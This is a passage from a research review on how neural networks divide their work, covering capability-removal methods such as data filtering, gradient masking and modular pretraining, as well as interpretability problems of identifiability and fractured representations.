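Selective gradient masking was much harder to undo than RMU and about as hard to undo as filtering. It was slightly harder to undo than the weaker filter, but that difference probably means little. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training the model on the weaker filter's data early, so that its general knowledge was as poor as the masked model's, the two models relearned the removed knowledge at the same rate.

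The masked model's general knowledge was slightly worse, equivalent to losing about 5% of its training. It also did worse than an ordinary model on medicine, chemistry and the environment, though better than the model that had seen no articles on those subjects. Even leaving out only the biology articles made a model worse at these subjects. This supports the forked-path argument, since some of what a model learns from biology articles evidently helps it with related subjects.

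### Modules that developers can switch back on

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each MLP layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The output of a layer is

*h*<sub>out</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *m*<sub>i</sub>*E*<sub>i</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>),

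where *E*<sub>i</sub> is a module and *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The main module, which handles general text, is always on.

A developer could switch on a model's virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, rather than choose one set of abilities for all users. This doesn't help with an open-weight release, where the developer would have to delete the module for everyone.

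When all the training text was correctly labelled, the modular models closely matched models trained on filtered data at every size. A single training run produced a general model and four specialised versions, which would have taken five runs with filtering. Performance on general text stayed close to an ordinary model's, and the removed subjects were much harder to restore than after a standard unlearning method.

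The modules' main advantage over filtering appeared when half the labels were missing. Among models with 800 million parameters, the modular model was about as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, while the filtered model matched one that had completed 85%. General language skills account for much of a small model's performance on any subject, which helps explain why even the lower figure is as high as 60%. With complete labels, the gap between ordinary and modular models on the removed subjects widened as the models grew.

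These results come from measuring how well models predict text, so they don't show whether a model could still help with a hazardous task. Roland and colleagues also accept that perhaps no method can separate capabilities that overlap substantially. Imposing a division on a model can keep it from mixing subjects unnecessarily, but it doesn't change what knowledge each subject requires.

Routing normally requires training a new model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to apply it to an existing mixture-of-experts model, by training the model further so that hazardous knowledge moves into removable experts. This further training doesn't change the attention and embedding weights, so any hazardous knowledge in them would presumably remain.

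### Leaving the material out of training

Filtering the training data requires no knowledge of how a model divides its work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In one version, they discarded all the flagged documents, between 8% and 9% of the total. In another, they restored flagged documents from the final stage of training that a small language model classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

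The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original test just by always choosing the longest answer, so they made stricter versions. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the best of those earlier safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

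O'Brien and colleagues observed no damage to unrelated abilities, such as common-sense reasoning and knowledge of subjects outside biology. Losing knowledge of harmless biology is more of a concern. Shilov and colleagues report that the filter flags 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. When choosing training data, a developer also has to decide what to do with a virology paper that would help with both vaccines and weapons.

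A filtered model can still use hazardous information given in the prompt, because removing knowledge from a model doesn't remove its general ability to apply that knowledge. Adding a safeguard after training reduced this problem, but none of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with hazardous information in the prompt.

### A filtered model that can still hack

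Filtering had a much smaller effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
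|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The upgrade added 48 percentage points without the material and would have added 57 with it, so leaving it out prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

One likely reason is that Moonshot, unlike O'Brien and colleagues, did not start from scratch. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. Leaving material out of the additional training can't erase what K3 had already learned.

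Hacking may also be harder to filter than biology facts, because a model that is very good at programming could work out many attacks without having read about them. That would be an example of the exception in the 2024 proposal. But the filter may instead have missed too much, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. Either way, the scores show that removing the obvious material doesn't guarantee a large effect on a capable model.

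The released model can still do ordinary programming, a related skill. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Comparing this with the uncut version's score on the same test would show whether the cuts lowered its performance.

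## What the cases assume and where they differ

The nine cases divide networks into different kinds of parts and work at very different scales. The table covers the main studies in each case. Its last column shows which of the three hoped-for uses the case is relevant to: interpreting a model, explaining its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, or removing capabilities.

| Case | Unit of division | How researchers find it | Largest model tested | Use |
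|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 proposal | Tasks | Task distances | None | All three |
| Clustering gradients | Groups of predictions | Similar gradients | 19 million parameters, without embeddings | Interpretation |
| Separate subroutines | Sets of weights | Trained masks | Wide ResNet50 | Interpretation |
| Addition | Features, neurons or circles | Substitute networks, ablation, fitted formulas | Llama3-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Interpretation |
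| Parameter decomposition | Rank-one matrices | Training with ablations | 67 million parameters | Interpretation, removal |
| Combining two facts | Stored facts in early and late layers | Reading and swapping activations | Eight-layer transformer | Unfamiliar inputs |
| Predicting behaviour | Attention heads or directions | Attention patterns, swapped activations | Llama-3-8B | Unfamiliar inputs |
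| Narrowing to one skill | Neurons and residual dimensions | Ablation scores | Llama-3.2-1B | Removal |
| Removing hazardous knowledge | Layers, or parts reserved in advance | Probes, or routing during training | 9 billion parameters | Removal |

Nobody has yet divided up a whole large model. The only method in this report that splits all the layers of a language model has done so on a model with 67 million parameters. The studies of addition examined much larger models by following one simple task.

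The cases also differ in whether a person has to specify the subtasks in advance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, which splits a network into parts and then works out what each part does, from concept-based interpretability, which starts with a concept and looks for parts that match it. Gradient clustering and parameter decomposition are reverse engineering, so they can find subtasks nobody expected. Learned masks and swapped activations can only test subtasks a person has already thought of.

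### Different inputs use different parts

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that inputs don't all use every part of a network equally, since otherwise there would be nothing to separate. They describe two ways a part can be inactive on a given input. A weight matrix may read from directions in which the current activations are zero, or a neuron's summed input may be negative, so that it outputs zero and affects nothing later. The gates in the hand-built parity networks are inactive in the second way whenever their control bit is off.

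The best evidence for the assumption in an ordinary language model is probably the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, in which each prediction needed only a small fraction of the parts. But the training penalised every part it marked as needed, so the low count is partly a product of the method. Switching off the other parts also made the model clearly worse, so they evidently make small contributions that add up. Bushnaq and colleagues allow for this with a weaker version of the assumption, in which a network uses all its mechanisms but not by the same amount on every input. That version seems safe, but it makes whether a part counts as "unused" depend on how much error a researcher will accept.

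Researchers usually ablate a part to test whether an input uses it, but neuroscientists have found that this can make a part seem needed when it isn't, or unneeded when it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing it disrupts singing at once by disturbing circuits further along, but birds with permanent damage there soon recover their song. In mice, one hemisphere can make up for the other. When experimenters briefly silenced a movement-planning area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced the area in both hemispheres, it did not recover in time. Anyone who tested one hemisphere at a time might have concluded that neither was needed.

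Language models have similar backups, since later parts can partly compensate for an ablated attention head. The effects of ablating parts on familiar bracket strings correlate weakly with the effects on unfamiliar ones, so a part that looks unused in one setting can matter in another.

### There is one correct division

Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence singles out one explanation or fits several equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested it on a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the parity of two bits. They listed every circuit in it and found 85 that still gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed.

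They then tried to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. A single neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose it outputs 0 when both bits are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. The neuron detects that at least one bit is on if any positive output counts as a yes, or that both are on if only a 2 counts. Each reading had to fit the neurons before and after it, but the average circuit still had about 536 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits.

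Working in the opposite direction, the researchers also took two different algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate results when values were swapped between inputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to assign their intermediate results to groups of neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. The problem may therefore be less severe in language models, which learn many tasks. But it's hard to know how much less, because a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

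These counts come from a lenient test, in which a circuit only has to work with everything else switched off. Parameter decomposition requires that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, which is much harder to meet. Repeated decompositions of the same model matched only loosely, so this requirement has not produced a unique answer either.

Perhaps researchers should look for agreement at a coarser level. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly stable during training while the parts that perform it change. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by checking whether larger or smaller units explain the behaviour better.

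### How much freedom to allow in matching

A more general problem concerns the swaps that researchers use to show that a network computes some intermediate result. These experiments first translate the activations into new coordinates, then replace some of the coordinates with their values from another input, and translate back. If φ is the translation, the new activation is

*h*<sub>new</sub> = φ<sup>−1</sup>(φ(*h*<sub>1</sub>), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(*h*<sub>2</sub>)).

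In counterfactual simulation, φ is linear, which amounts to choosing directions, but the definition doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it.

The proof also assumes that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps, that every input produces different activations in every layer, and that each layer has activations that lead to each possible answer. The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable. A flexible enough φ can then do the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. It can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's intermediate result and store it in the coordinates to be swapped. When translating back, it can choose activations that produce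 the answer the algorithm requires.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tried to match an algorithm for indirect object identification to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible φ, the match was perfect even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

One reply is to allow only linear translations. In the largest of these models, a linear φ came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model's ability did. The researchers find this suggestive but say they can't give a formal reason to prefer linear maps. There is also growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly.

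Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply differently. They compare the proof to an old philosophical argument that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. They accept that the network implements all these algorithms but deny that all of them explain it. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a contrived translation is unlikely to do so. The flexible maps did fail in this way, matching poorly when the test sentences contained names absent from the sentences used to fit φ.

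Restricting φ to linear maps is not enough by itself. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a "carry the one" signal in Llama-3.1-8B as it added two-digit numbers. Earlier researchers had not found one using rotations, the usual kind of linear map, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues did with a slightly more flexible linear map. Copying the signal from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps often worked.

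But when the researchers removed the two directions, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. It seems that one direction happens to distinguish sums with a carry from sums without, and the other can push the answer up or down by ten. The map connects them, but the model apparently doesn't use that connection when it adds. Backup parts could also explain the small drop, so this is strong evidence but not proof. The result fits the three accounts of two-digit addition, none of which includes a carry.

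Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity was not enough to single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid circuit. They think stricter causal tests are more promising, including tests of whether the parts left out of an explanation have no effect. They also suggest that a unique explanation may not be needed. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

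That seems right for interpretation and prediction, because two explanations that both pass tests on new inputs are both useful. But one explanation may not be enough to remove a capability, since a developer who deletes only one of several circuits for a task may leave the others able to perform it.

### The division is clean

Even a unique division might be too messy to use. Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms where one would do. "Entangled" means that behaviours that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a "unified factored representation".

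Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a pair of networks that draw the same skull. The first evolved on the Picbreeder website, where users picked their favourites from 15 images at a time and an algorithm bred new networks from the ones that drew them. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. To make the second, they gave a network of the same design random weights and trained it to copy the picture.

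The skull is nearly symmetrical. In the evolved network, the symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, so the same parts of the network draw both sides, whereas in the trained network it appears only at the output. When the researchers varied one weight at a time, some weights in the evolved network controlled a recognisable feature, such as how far the mouth opens, and one made the skull wink. In the trained network, every change they tried only distorted the picture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast in a pair of networks that draw a butterfly.

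Kumar and colleagues have much weaker evidence from language models. In three trials of each question, GPT-3 always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly, but always gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They conclude that it used different algorithms for the two questions, but it could also have had a single adder and misread one of the lists. They acknowledge that such mistakes become rarer in larger models, but point out that correct answers don't rule out fracture, as in the skull example.

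The other cases offer better evidence, but it is mixed. The network that learned addition twice was fractured, as were the transformers that needed a second copy of each fact in their late layers. The parity networks whose skills could not be separated by pruning were entangled. But Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same feature for 6 + 9 in sums, journal citations and astronomical tables, as expected of a unified representation.

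Kumar and colleagues also examined the skull networks along the main directions of variation in their activations, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered. They ran these checks because the network might store its concepts in directions rather than in single neurons, and so look orderly when examined that way. That was partly true of the tanh network, whose two tasks seemed inseparable until researchers ablated directions.

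It is less clear that gradient training is the cause. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to this kind of problem, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. The two networks also differ in more than their training algorithm. The evolved network developed through a long series of simpler images that people liked, while the other was trained only on the finished skull. Kumar and colleagues accept this, and suspect that the problem is training towards a single fixed goal.

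How cleanly a network divides its work therefore seems to depend on how it was trained. Penalizing unneeded weights produced compact subnetworks, and routing whole documents to the same experts made a model much easier to cut down. It would be unwise to assume, without testing, that a model trained in the ordinary way divides its work cleanly.

### Capabilities are a stock of separate circuits

Michaud and colleagues end their study of narrow models by asking what the intelligence of general models consists of. One possibility is a large, varied collection of task-specific circuits. Another is a single algorithm that the model applies to everything.

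If a model is a collection of circuits, a developer should be able to copy the relevant ones into a small model that does one task as well as the original, or delete a dangerous circuit and keep the rest. On unfamiliar inputs, the model's success would depend on whether it already has a suitable circuit and activates it, so a map of the circuits would be a good guide to where the model will fail.

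If a model is mostly one algorithm, a strong narrow model would need nearly all the machinery of a general one. Removing a dangerous skill would either damage all its other skills or leave the model able to work the skill out again. Such a model should also handle unfamiliar inputs better, and its limits would be harder to predict from a list of the tasks it saw in training.

The cases suggest that a network's abilities rely on a mixture of separate and shared parts. DeepSeek-R1 behaved like a collection of separate parts when researchers cut it down to one subject, but most of its useful experts served several subjects. Kimi K3.1 Pro's remaining skill at hacking may also come partly from general programming ability.

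It may help to separate facts from operations. A network that stores a fact once and can reach it from anywhere will use it to answer more kinds of questions, and a developer has only one copy to delete. The more widely a network reuses an operation, such as combining two facts, the better it should handle new combinations, but the more damage removing that operation would do.

Most dangerous capabilities probably require both facts that few other tasks need and a general ability to use such facts. A developer can try to remove the facts, but the general ability will remain, as it did in the models trained without text on biological threats.
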